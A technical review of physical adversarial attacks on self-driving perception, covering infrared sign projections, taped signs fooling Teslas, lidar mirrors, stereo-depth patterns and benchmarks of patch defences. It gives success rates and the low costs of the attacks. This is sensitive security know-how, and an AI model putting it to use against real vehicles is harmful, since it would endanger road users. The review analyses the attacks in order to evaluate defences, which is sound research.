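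In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) aimed infrared lasers at signs and tested four cameras that respond to infrared. Their attack success rate reached 100% in stationary indoor tests and was at least 80.5% in outdoor tests with a moving vehicle. A leading certified defence wrongly certified at least 33.5% of the cases. Reflected light can cover more of a sign than the patch size for which the defence's proof holds.

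Sato and colleagues built a detector based on physical properties of laser light, such as the grainy speckle it leaves when it reflects off a surface. The detector caught 96% of their own attacks. Within two years, another group had developed an infrared attack that didn't use a laser.

### The near-infrared attack of 2026

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues presented *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* at NDSS, a leading security conference, in February 2026. They projected an infrared pattern onto a sign with equipment that cost less than $50 and took tens of seconds to set up. They estimated that earlier laser attacks had cost thousands of dollars and that a proper infrared projector costs tens of thousands. Their ordinary infrared light produces no strong speckle, so they argue that the laser detector would not catch it, but they could not test this because they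 didn't have the detector's code.

The control this attack gives matters more than its low price. Zimmer and colleagues could choose which wrong answer a classifier gave, such as reading a limit of 100 as 30, whereas the laser attacks could not target a particular answer. They tested five goals with real signs and cameras, using ten patterns for each goal in the stationary tests. The table gives the attack success rates.

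| Goal | Indoors, stationary | Outdoors, stationary | Moving at 10 km/h | Moving at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Raise the speed limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Turn a stop sign into a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Cause any misreading | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

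A stationary result of 100% means all ten patterns worked. The moving results are shares of video frames, recorded from 30 metres away until the car passed the sign, which takes 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h. The team did not drive faster than that, for safety reasons. In one video of 163 frames, only one frame broke the run of identical wrong answers, so checking for consistency over time would probably not have exposed the attack.

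The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, the light level of a dull day. Lux measures how much light falls on a surface, and direct sunlight can exceed 100,000 lux. A lamp adds a fixed amount of light, so its effect shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. If it adds the equivalent of 500 lux of daylight to the camera's signal, it brightens the sign by 50% at 1,000 lux and by 0.5% at 100,000 lux.

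The researchers' simulations show how quickly this takes effect. The first four rows are for a classifier of German signs, and the last is for the detector YOLOv8.

| Goal | 10 lux | 3,000 lux | 5,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit | 96.1% | 81.4% | 4.7% |
| Raise the speed limit | 99.9% | 95.9% | 10.4% |
| Turn a stop sign into a speed limit | 76.4% | 57.2% | 1.3% |
| Cause any misreading | 95.1% | 89.0% | 28.6% |
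| Hide the sign | 100% | 99.2% | 84.5% |

At 5,000 lux, making the detector report a particular wrong sign is almost impossible. Hiding the sign still works in most of the simulated cases, but this version of YOLOv8 had a mean average precision of only 64.9% even on clean images. A stronger lamp would work in brighter surroundings, but it would probably be bulkier and easier to find. For now, the attack is suited to dusk, night, tunnels, car parks and gloomy weather. Headlights don't prevent it, because European rules limit the light they may throw upwards to about 22 lux at the height of a sign 9 metres away.

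Zimmer and colleagues also assume that the car relies on vision alone and that its camera has no infrared filter. Whether a map would catch such errors is disputed. They name the Tesla Model 3 as a car without filters, and Mobileye and Mercedes as companies with infrared-sensitive systems. They informed all three companies. They tested the attack only on research models and separate cameras, not on a production car.

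They also assume that the attacker can submit images to the classifier and see its scores. They suggest doing this through a debugging interface or by watching the dashboard of one's own car. But a dashboard normally shows only the final classification, and the search for a pattern relies on small changes in the scores.

Attackers without access to the target model's scores can build a pattern on one model and use it against another. In simulations, patterns built on one sign classifier fooled a different one in 56 to 77% of cases, compared with more than 95% on the original. Hiding attacks transferred between the two detectors in about 93% of cases. Access to the scores therefore helps but is not essential, at least among research models.

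### The detector that came with it

Existing defences did not stop the attack. Smoothing the image, which replaces each pixel with a typical value from its neighbourhood, reduced the success rate in simulation from 95.2% to between 62 and 68%. Adversarial training reduced it to 62.9%. The researchers therefore built a detector that counts the shapes on a sign using SAM, the image-dividing model that PAD also uses. A projected pattern adds shapes, so the detector treats a sign with too many as suspicious.

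They report an F1 score of up to 99%. F1 combines two questions: how many of the altered signs the detector catches, and how many of its alarms are right. The formula is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

The F1 score reaches 100% only if there are no misses and no false alarms. The 99% score comes from 400 altered and 54 clean stationary pictures. The published rates imply about 392 hits, 8 misses and no false alarms, which gives 784 / 792, or 99%.

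In pictures from the moving car, F1 fell to 85%. The rates imply that the detector caught about 865 of the 1,158 altered pictures, missing a quarter of them, and wrongly flagged about 16 of the 476 clean ones (3.4%). Zimmer and colleagues think the main reason is that distant signs are too small for SAM to segment properly. This matters because a car most needs the warning while it is still some way from the sign. F1 also depends on the proportion of altered pictures, and altered signs are far rarer on real roads than in this test.

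Even the 85% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold from the same pictures they used to measure performance. They also needed different thresholds for stationary pictures (22 shapes) and moving ones (9 shapes), so a car would have to select the right one as it approached.

They report no test against an adaptive attacker. All the altered pictures came from their earlier experiments, in which the patterns only had to fool the sign reader. An attacker who knew about the detector would look for patterns that also kept the number of shapes low. The simulations suggest this is possible, since much sparser patterns still succeeded against the German classifier in 57 to 87% of cases, depending on the goal. Nobody has shown that such patterns would evade the detector on a real sign, but the 99% figure doesn't measure how well it would catch them.

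### A remote-controlled display

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, June 2026) describes an infrared display that an attacker mounts in front of a sign and controls remotely. While the display is off, the sign looks almost normal, and nearly all the tested models read it correctly. The attacker could switch the display on for one chosen car.

The results varied widely among the 12 models. With the largest display in front of a stop sign, ResNet-50 failed in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 metres. ConvNeXt base, trained on the same German signs, failed in at most 22.5% of frames at any distance. Most of the other models classified the stop sign correctly at 5 metres, which may be too late for a car to stop. In five slow drives through an indoor car park, with a smaller display on a 30 km/h sign, the attack's success rate ranged from 23 to 98%,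 depending on the model and the run.

The display builds up its image over a short interval, and the camera captures all of it only if the exposure lasts at least that long. Daylight exposures are too short, so the display, like the projected pattern, is suited to attacks in poor light.

Kühr and colleagues also built a simple detector that looks for the magenta fringe their camera records around very bright infrared light. It caught between 55 and 99% of the attacks, depending on the setting, and raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images, far fewer than the shape counter raised. However, the clean images were video frames of the same few signs. The fringe depends on the sensor, so each type of camera would need its own version of the detector. The team doesn't report trying to evade it.

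### What an infrared filter would cost

A filter that keeps infrared light from reaching the sensor stops infrared attacks, even those with better patterns. Kühr and colleagues photographed the active display with two cameras that had the same sensor, one with a filter and one without. Two classifiers misread every picture from the unfiltered camera and none from the filtered one. The filter does not stop attacks that use shadows, projected signs or other visible light.

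An infrared filter worsens a camera's night vision by removing some of the little light available. Zimmer and colleagues warn that cameras would have more trouble with lane markings, and consider filters impractical for this reason and because of the expense. Tesla alone sold more than 600,000 cars in the United States in 2023, each with several cameras. A car missing a pedestrian on an unlit road is a more common danger than an infrared lamp beside a stop sign, but neither group measured how much a filter would reduce night vision, so it's hard to say whether filters would do more harm than good.

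Zimmer and colleagues tried putting an infrared-absorbing film on the sign instead, but it made the sign harder to recognise in ordinary light. Some security cameras have a filter that moves aside after dark. In a car, such a filter would protect the camera by day, when sunlight already weakens the attack, but leave it exposed at night. A car could have two forward cameras, only one of them with a filter, and treat a disagreement between them as a warning, but neither group tested this.

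## 2019 to 2025: attacks tried on production cars

A production car combines its sign classifier with tracking, memory and sometimes a map, so an attack that fools a research model may have no effect on it. Few researchers have tested whether it does. In 2019, hackers made a Tesla veer into the wrong lane by putting stickers on the road, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020). The best-known road-sign test followed in February 2020.

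### Tape on a speed-limit sign

The security company McAfee spent 18 months studying attacks on sign recognition. Its researchers first tested computer-generated stickers on their own sign classifier, which was connected to a webcam. When they tried stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, the cars read a 35 mph sign as 85. The team then reduced the number of stickers and found that one short strip of black tape was enough.

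Attacks usually work less well on systems they weren't designed for, but these cars were easier to fool than the laboratory classifier, which had needed four stickers in exact positions.

The error could also affect the car's speed, because double-tapping the lever switched on cruise control with the recognised limit as its target. In the test, the car started to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

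The cameras came from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems. A Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would make a person read 85 too, and the company did not regard the test as an attack. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it. That fits Mobileye's view equally well, because people who read the sign as 85 would have no reason to suspect that tape had changed the number.

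If Mobileye was right, the camera read the sign much as a person would, and a detector that looks for strange textures would have found nothing. A plausibility check would have worked better, since hardly any American road has a limit of 85 mph. The spokesperson also said that self-driving cars would supplement their sensors with other data, such as maps built from many cars' observations.

The weakness may have been limited to one generation of cameras. The tape did not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, though McAfee called its testing of that car "very limited". McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced plans to fix the existing hardware. McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020).

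### Four cars on a rooftop

A test of one old camera is weak evidence about production cars in general. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 or 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models and did not say which one they hadn't tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They call the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limit signs, and C2 recognised both, which made five pairs of car and sign type.

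Wang and colleagues looked for hiding attacks that had already fooled an unfamiliar model in physical tests, and found three that used stickers or posters: the 2018 version of RP2 for detectors, SIB from 2019, and FTE from 2022. FTE's developers had also reported success against an unnamed production car. None of the three attacks had publicly released code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their developers. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the original research models.

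The researchers computed each attack on two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and transferred it to the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the researchers drove each one three times. They ran the tests on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, the maximum allowed there. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to recognise an unaltered sign.

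An attack counted as successful only if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The timing differs because these cars display a new speed limit only once it applies.

| Attack | Transfer success rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
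| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The cars recognised the clean signs in every run. Only two attacks succeeded: the version of RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and the version of SIB computed on YOLOv5. Each made C2 miss the stop sign in all three runs, but neither stopped C2 from recognising the speed-limit sign.

The result is still worrying for owners of C2, because a car from a leading brand missed a stop sign more often than research models had in the original transfer tests. Wang and colleagues can only guess that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or may use an older type of model. They told all four manufacturers about the results.

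The gap between 51.6% and 6.7% exaggerates how much better the cars did, because the two figures measure different things. The original papers mostly averaged results over video frames or distance ranges, while the new study judged whole approaches to a sign. Three runs are also very few, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three in one case out of eight. Even so, testing one car took more than two hours, and the researchers worried that the light would change too much if they continued.

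They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because they counted all the cars sold by the five brands on the list, one of which they did not test, and assumed that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

### What the cars remember

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues examined how long the cars retained a sign. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been.

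C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit as they passed the spot where the sign had been, even after a minute's wait. C2 did the same with speed limits, and kept a stop sign on its display until it had passed the spot. C1 had dropped the stop sign in every run, even after the shortest wait. Tracking doesn't last that long, so it can't explain the results for C2, C3 and C4. These three cars have a spatial memory, which stores the sign's type and position until the car has driven past.

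The car stores each sign it recognises because a speed limit applies from the sign onwards, and a lorry may block the camera's view before the car gets there. A hiding attack must therefore work throughout the approach, since the car will store the sign if it recognises it even briefly, whereas an appearing attack needs to work only once.

### Two formulas for a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this into a calculation. Suppose the car can recognise a clean sign from a distance d, travels at speed v and needs to detect the sign for a time t before it stores it. During that time it covers a distance of v × t, so the approach has

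m = d / (v × t)

segments, each long enough for the car to store the sign. A car that travels at 10 metres a second (36 km/h), can recognise a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it has five segments of 10 metres.

Let h₁ be the success rate of a hiding attack in the first segment, h₂ in the second, and so on. The attack works on the whole approach only if it works in every segment, so the rates multiply:

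hiding success = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

For an appearing attack, with success rates a₁, a₂ and so on, it is easier to calculate the chance of failure. The attack fails only if it fails in every segment, and the chance of that is (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ). Therefore

appearing success = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

If both kinds of attack work half the time in each of five segments, the usual average over the approach is 50% for both. The formulas give very different results:

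- **Hiding:** 0.5⁵ = 0.031, or about 3%.
- **Appearing:** 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969, or about 97%.

Published tests rarely divide the approach into exactly these segments. They usually give one success rate for each of n equal distance ranges, such as 0 to 5 metres and 5 to 10 metres. Each range then contains m/n segments, and the researchers assume that the attack does equally well in all of them. A range with hiding rate hᵢ therefore contributes hᵢ multiplied by itself m/n times, which gives the two final formulas:

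SysHA = h₁<sup>m/n</sup> × h₂<sup>m/n</sup> × … × hₙ<sup>m/n</sup>

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)<sup>m/n</sup> × (1 − a₂)<sup>m/n</sup> × … × (1 − aₙ)<sup>m/n</sup>

SysHA is the system-level success rate for hiding attacks, and SysAA is the rate for appearing attacks. If a hiding attack never works in one of the ranges, its SysHA is zero, even if it works well in the others.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the segments are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose an attack works all the way to the sign on dull days and never on sunny ones, and half the days are dull. Its success rate in every segment is still 50%, but it hides the sign on half of all approaches, rather than the 3% that multiplying gives. An appearing attack with the same pattern also succeeds on half, rather than 97%. Real attacks probably fall between independence and this example, since neighbouring segments share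 the same light and camera. Hiding a sign is still never easier than making one appear if both attacks have the same success rate in each segment.

### The earlier attacks, recalculated

Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to the three attacks they had tried on the cars. They printed the altered stop signs, tested them outdoors at distances up to 30 metres, and averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. In this white-box test, they ran each attack against the type of model its developers had used.

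| Attack | Average over distances | Weakest distance range | Whole approach (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% at 5–10 m | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% at 5–10 m | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% at 15–20 m | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 74.5% of cases at 25 to 30 metres and 88.9% within 5 metres, but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres and 13.6% at 10 to 15 metres. A car with spatial memory would almost certainly recognise the sign in the middle of the approach and keep it in memory.

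The recalculation underrates RP2 as a way to cause a crash. RP2 hid the stop sign almost every time at more than 20 metres and became unreliable only at shorter distances. A car at 30 mph needs about 23 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time, so a sign that first appears on the dashboard at 10 metres appears too late, yet the formula counts this as a failed attack. Late recognition of a speed limit sign does much less harm.

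The researchers then transferred the attacks to six other detectors. The attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time on average by the usual measure and 12.6% over a whole approach. RP2 and FTE succeeded over a whole approach more often in this test (14.5% and 11.0%) than in the white-box test, although an attacker who knows the model should do better. The transfer figures are six-model averages, so a few models that were easy to fool at every distance may have raised them.

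Appearing attacks also do better when success is calculated over the whole approach. The appearing version of SIB had a calculated success rate of 87.6% in the white-box setting and 64.2% after transfer, although the usual measure had ranked the hiding version higher in both cases. More sophisticated designs gain an attacker very little. One such design raised the appearing version of RP2 from under 70% to over 80% in the usual measure, but its whole-approach rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

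Wang and colleagues did not try any appearing attack on their four cars, so these high figures come from the formula and research models. There is little evidence from the road. Wang and colleagues list one earlier study that tried an appearing attack on a Tesla, and in 2020 Nassi and colleagues stopped a Tesla with a stop sign that appeared briefly on a screen.

A defence against hiding attacks has to restore the sign only once during the approach, which suits slow methods such as PatchCleanser that can process only a few frames. A defence against appearing attacks has to work every time, because the car may store a false sign after a single failure. The formulas also leave out misreading attacks, such as the tape on the 35 mph sign. If a later reading replaces the stored one, the attacker has to fool the car when it is close to the speed-limit sign. Otherwise, the attacker has to fool it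 when it is still far away.

### Does memory explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on the cars. The calculated transfer rate of 12.6% is much closer to the observed 6.7% than to the 51.6% in the original papers.

The individual cars don't fit this explanation well. C1, the only car without spatial memory, resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while the only car fooled, C2, has spatial memory. If memory were the main protection, C1 should have been the easiest target. One car is too few to rule the explanation out, since C1 may have a better detector. The researchers also had no pair of cars that differed only in memory, and no car without memory that read speed limits, so the road tests can't show how much memory contributed.

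Poor transfer alone could explain many of the failures. Even against C2's stop sign, four of the six attacks failed every time, and the other two each worked in only one of their two versions.

By the researchers' own formula, the low speed of the rooftop test also made it unusually difficult for hiding attacks, and some that failed there might work in normal traffic. If a car can recognise a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it, the approach has about 22 one-second segments at 5 mph but fewer than four at 30 mph. A hiding attack must work in every segment, so one that works 90% of the time in each would succeed on 9% of approaches at 5 mph and on about two-thirds at 30 mph. The low speed may also have helped C1 by giving it plenty of time to recognise the stop sign close up.

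The calculation that gave 12.6% assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph, so its rough agreement with tests at 5 mph only weakly supports the explanation. The low test speed also makes the two successes on C2 look more impressive, because those patches kept the sign off the display during three slow approaches, when the car had many chances to recognise it.

### Checking the sign against a map

The signs in the rooftop tests were temporary and appeared on no map, so the cars could not have used map data to check what the camera detected. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of the 13 American-market brands with sign recognition. For 12 of them, including all the brands they tested, they found no evidence that the system used anything except the camera. Their results therefore apply to camera systems, and a car with a good map might do better on a real road.

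A sticker can't alter a map, so a car whose map contains a permanent stop sign can warn the driver even when the camera misses the sign. This makes maps especially useful against hiding attacks. A map would also have contradicted the 85 mph reading on a road with a 35 mph limit.

The car then has to decide which source to believe, and every simple rule leaves an opening:

- **Trust the camera.** A convincing fake sign works. The European rule for speed assistance leans this way.
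- **Trust the map.** The car ignores new signs and temporary limits at roadworks.
- **Take the lower limit.** Nobody can make the car speed up by altering a sign, but a false 20 on a motorway can make it slow down.

Treating every contradiction as an emergency would be worse, because cameras and maps often disagree for harmless reasons. An attacker could then cause disruption just by creating a conflict that makes the car brake, as the projected pedestrian did with a Tesla in 2020, even if the system never classifies a false sign as real.

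A warning is a reasonable response in a car with an attentive driver, who can look at the road and decide. A car that drives itself needs a graded response, such as slowing gently while it collects more frames. This does little harm if the alarm is false, but may not be enough if the car has missed a stop sign.

### Checking the camera against other sensors

Many cars have radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and some have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors are a limited check on sign recognition because they can't normally read the printed number. Lidar can show whether a solid board stands where the camera reports a sign, which would expose a projection onto a distant wall but not tape on a real sign.

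They are more useful for detecting vehicles and other obstacles. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone have limited effect in cars with several sensors, and proposed software that monitors how much the sensors disagree. This check is weaker if the attacker can keep the false data consistent. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier ways of feeding false points to a lidar could not disrupt systems that combined it with a camera, but that a new attack that took the camera's view into account could.

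A second sensor also doesn't guarantee that the software makes good use of it. In October 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five research systems that combine a camera with radar, using recorded drives and disturbing one sensor at a time. The table shows how much the average precision of the two object detectors fell relative to undisturbed data.

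| Disturbance | CRN | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|
| Mild motion blur in the camera image | 14% | 20% |
| Strong motion blur in the camera image | 25% | 25% |
| Loss of 70% of the radar points | 3% | 3% |

The small effect of losing radar data mostly reflects how little these detectors depend on radar, rather than robustness. They typically use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match. If the camera misses an object, the radar can rarely correct the mistake. The three other systems estimate distances, and mild blur more than tripled the average error in one of them.

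Zhou and colleagues simulated blur and lens distortion, not stickers, and did not test sign recognition or production cars. Their results still undermine the assumption that adding a sensor always makes a car harder to fool. They recommend that the software estimate each sensor's reliability separately, compare the sensors and gradually reduce its functions when one becomes unreliable.

### False distances

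A car can also measure distance with two cameras side by side, a method called stereo vision. Nearby objects shift more between the two pictures than distant ones, and the distance follows from

distance = f × b / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, b the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

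To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both pictures. A regular pattern, such as the bars of a fence, makes this difficult because each bar looks like the next. If the bars are 10 pixels apart and the software matches a bar with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 40 or 20 pixels instead of 30. The fence then seems to be 7.5 or 15 metres away.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack by a team led by Sara Rampazzi. The team projected a repeating pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which caused an autonomous car's perception system to underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi warned that a sudden hard stop could endanger the vehicles behind, and that ordinary objects can cause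 the same error without an attacker.

The team found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and reported that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. Earlier work suggests that size and design matter. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated pattern on a small patch hardly changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. The study concluded that small patches need a more carefully designed pattern. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covered an entire vehicle with a computed texture that blends it into the background of the depth estimate, and tested the effect on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

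A false distance could undermine the defences against phantoms, because these defences use depth to decide whether an object is real. Rampazzi's team developed countermeasures to the matching error. For conventional algorithms, their software recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. The approach doesn't depend on a list of known attacks, and it would also help with ordinary fences. The researchers tested it in simulations and on a real vehicle.

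### Mirrors and film

Lidar has its own weaknesses. Two studies in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle-security conference, describe attacks that interfere with the path of light without altering the car's software. One group, led from the University of Luxembourg, used flat mirrors, which can make a lidar report an obstacle in empty space or miss a real one. Even small mirrors that cost less than $60 produced false objects, which the software classified as vehicles in 74% of cases. The team traced the errors through the full driving software and found they could trigger emergency braking. Requiring the car to brake whenever any sensor reports an obstacle would make this attack easier.

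The other team, from the Technical University of Munich, used a film that bends light to shift a sensor's field of view. They tested it on lidar and cameras in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees seriously disrupted the camera's lane detection and the lidar's estimate of the car's own movement, and could send the car into the opposite lane. The object detectors put objects in the wrong places but remained nearly as confident as before, so monitoring their confidence would not have revealed the tampering.

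Unlike someone who alters a road sign, this attacker has to interfere with a particular car's sensors. That limits the number of victims and gives the owner a chance to find the film. The Munich team also proposed automatic checks that look for physical traces of the film in the sensor data and for scenes that don't make sense.

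## 2025 and 2026: can a system learn to detect a masked sign?

Until 2025 it was hard to tell which patch defence worked best, because developers had tested their methods on different attacks, patch sizes and positions. Zheng and colleagues put 11 defences through the same test. They used 13 attack methods to create 94 patches aimed at 11 object detectors, then pasted each patch into ordinary photographs to make 94,000 images.

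The detectors had to find people with patches on them, and the test included no road signs. A sign is flat, standardised and usually smaller in the picture than a pedestrian, so the results show how the methods compare with one another, but not how well they would protect a car's sign recognition.

### Eleven defences in one test

With no defence, the detectors found people with an average precision of 30.7%. The three best defences raised this to about 76%. The table shows eight of the nine uncertified methods. The "worst case" is the lowest result across all attacks and detectors.

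| Defence | Average precision | Worst case | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | more vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | vulnerable |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | easy to bypass |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | easy to bypass |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | held up fairly well |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | held up fairly well |
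| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | held up fairly well |

LGS, a simple filter from 2018, did better than several newer methods as long as the attacker ignored it. Jedi, DIFFender and Zmask, which looks for abnormally strong activity inside the network, were harder to evade but had the lowest scores when the attacker ignored them. PAD was both accurate and hard to evade, but took about 30 seconds per image. NutNet took 71 milliseconds and SAC, the fastest, took 44. At NutNet's speed, a car travelling at 50 km/h could check about 50 images in the last 50 metres before a sign, which is probably enough. No defence in the test was at once accurate, fast and resistant to adaptive attacks.

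A defence can also worsen detection. Without one, the detector YOLOv7 performed fairly well against the patches, with an average precision of 65.1%. Adding NutNet lowered this to 63.7%, and adding DIFFender lowered it to 56.5%.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone from 3 to 9 metres away. Defences that did well on image files generally did well here too, except PAD, which found the patches but also tended to mistake the people for patches and remove them. All the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, which is roughly how a driver approaches a sign.

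The certified defence ObjectSeeker guarantees some of its detections but loses accuracy as a result. On one detector, with one patch per person, it reached 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet. Both figures come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the defence, so they don't cover the case where a guarantee is most useful.

### Finding the patch and saving the picture

NAPGuard was by far the best at locating patches. NutNet was only average at this, yet it left attackers with the lowest success rate. This looks odd until one considers how researchers score the locating. They compare the pixels a defence marks as patch with the pixels that really belong to it:

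overlap = correctly marked / (correctly marked + missed + wrongly marked)

If a patch has 1,000 pixels, a defence that marks 800 of them and nothing else scores an overlap of 80%. A defence that marks all 1,000, plus 1,500 pixels of the wall behind, scores 40%. The first defence scores twice as high but leaves a fifth of the patch in place, which may be enough to fool the detector. The second removes the whole patch, along with some of the wall.

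This happened in the benchmark with patches from a method called DM-NAP. NAPGuard had an overlap of 35% and NutNet 13%, but average precision was higher with NutNet (81.3%) than with NAPGuard (74.0%).

Larger patches were easier to find, but the defences protected people less well against them, probably because removing a large patch leaves less of the person to recognise. The problem is worse for signs, since a speed limit is useless without its first digit. Detecting tampering is still useful when the software can't undo it, because the car can then treat the limit as unreadable.

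Average precision has its own flaw, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A patch can split the box around a pedestrian into several small boxes, none of which covers enough of the person to count as a match. Average precision then records a missed pedestrian and several false detections, even though a car would still brake for whatever is in those boxes.

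Cao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if no box touches the pedestrian. Their own patches succeeded in up to 52% of images on unfamiliar detectors and up to 54% on unfamiliar image collections. An image counts as a success if even one person in it goes undetected, so crowded scenes raise the success rate. They also found that patches computed on small images tend to fail on the larger ones that driving cameras produce. The benchmark's images were only 416 pixels square, so it may overstate how well the same patches would work against a car's cameras.

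For signs, the stricter measure would overstate the defender's success. Detecting half a pedestrian is reason enough to brake, but the detected half of a speed-limit sign may not contain the number.

### The price of looking natural

In the benchmark, most defences barely reacted to the natural-looking patches that attackers make with image generators. The table gives the average precision for five kinds of patch. GNAP and DM-NAP are the natural-looking ones.

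| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9% | 52.4% | 74.4% | 72.3% |
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 48.8% | 79.2% | 68.0% |
| TC-EGA | 44.4% | 58.8% | 68.2% | 80.2% |
| DM-NAP | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 81.3% |
| GNAP | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.3% | 80.5% |

SAC raised average precision by 12 to 18 points against the first three patches but by almost nothing against the natural-looking ones. Zheng and colleagues say the natural-looking patches bypass the defences, which is correct with respect to detection.

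But the first column shows that GNAP patches hid people poorly even with no defence running, leaving the detectors' average precision at 73.5%. AdvPatch, the crudest of the five, left it at 72.3% with NutNet running. An attacker who switched from AdvPatch to GNAP to get past NutNet would therefore hide people less well, since average precision with NutNet running would rise from 72.3% to 80.5%. The switch makes sense only against a weak defence such as SAC, or if the attacker mainly wants to avoid attention from people.

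The gains against natural-looking patches are also small partly because the detector already scores 73.5% without a defence, so a 40-point gain is impossible.

Earlier researchers thought natural-looking patches escape detection because they lack the fine detail of noisy ones. Zheng and colleagues measured the fine detail in both kinds and found little difference. They then compared the patches using a standard measure of how far apart two sets of images are. The noisy patches were close together and the natural-looking ones were more spread out, so a defence trained on noisy patches has in effect learned to recognise one family of pictures.

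If that is the reason, more varied training should help, and it did. The researchers retrained SAC, NAPGuard and a third method, Ad-YOLO, on part of their own collection. Average precision rose by a mean of 15.1 points across seven kinds of patch. NAPGuard's result against DM-NAP rose from 71.4% to 85.7%.

One result raises the average gain considerably. Against a patch printed on clothing, which was not in the new training set, SAC went from 4.2% to 71.3%. Without that case, the average gain is 12.5 points, and the median gain over all 21 combinations is 8 points. Ad-YOLO rose only from 18.3% to 22.4% against the same patch. Training on varied patches can therefore help against new ones, but the benefit depends heavily on the method. All the patches predated the retraining, so the comparison doesn't test the retrained version against patches designed to defeat it.

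### Patches around the edge

Attackers targeting road signs have meanwhile looked for places where a patch is less noticeable. Drivers look at the number or symbol in the middle of a sign, so Ji and colleagues confined their patch to a ring along the edge and matched its colours and texture to the sign. The ring covered less than 10% of the picture on average.

The attack succeeded 80 to 92% of the time on image files against four sign classifiers when it had full knowledge of the model. These are the best results from any of 100 rounds of training, so they somewhat overstate its effectiveness. The researchers then printed the altered signs that had transferred best to other classifiers on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The targeted classifier misread 78.3% of the photographs, and three others misread 43 to 52%.

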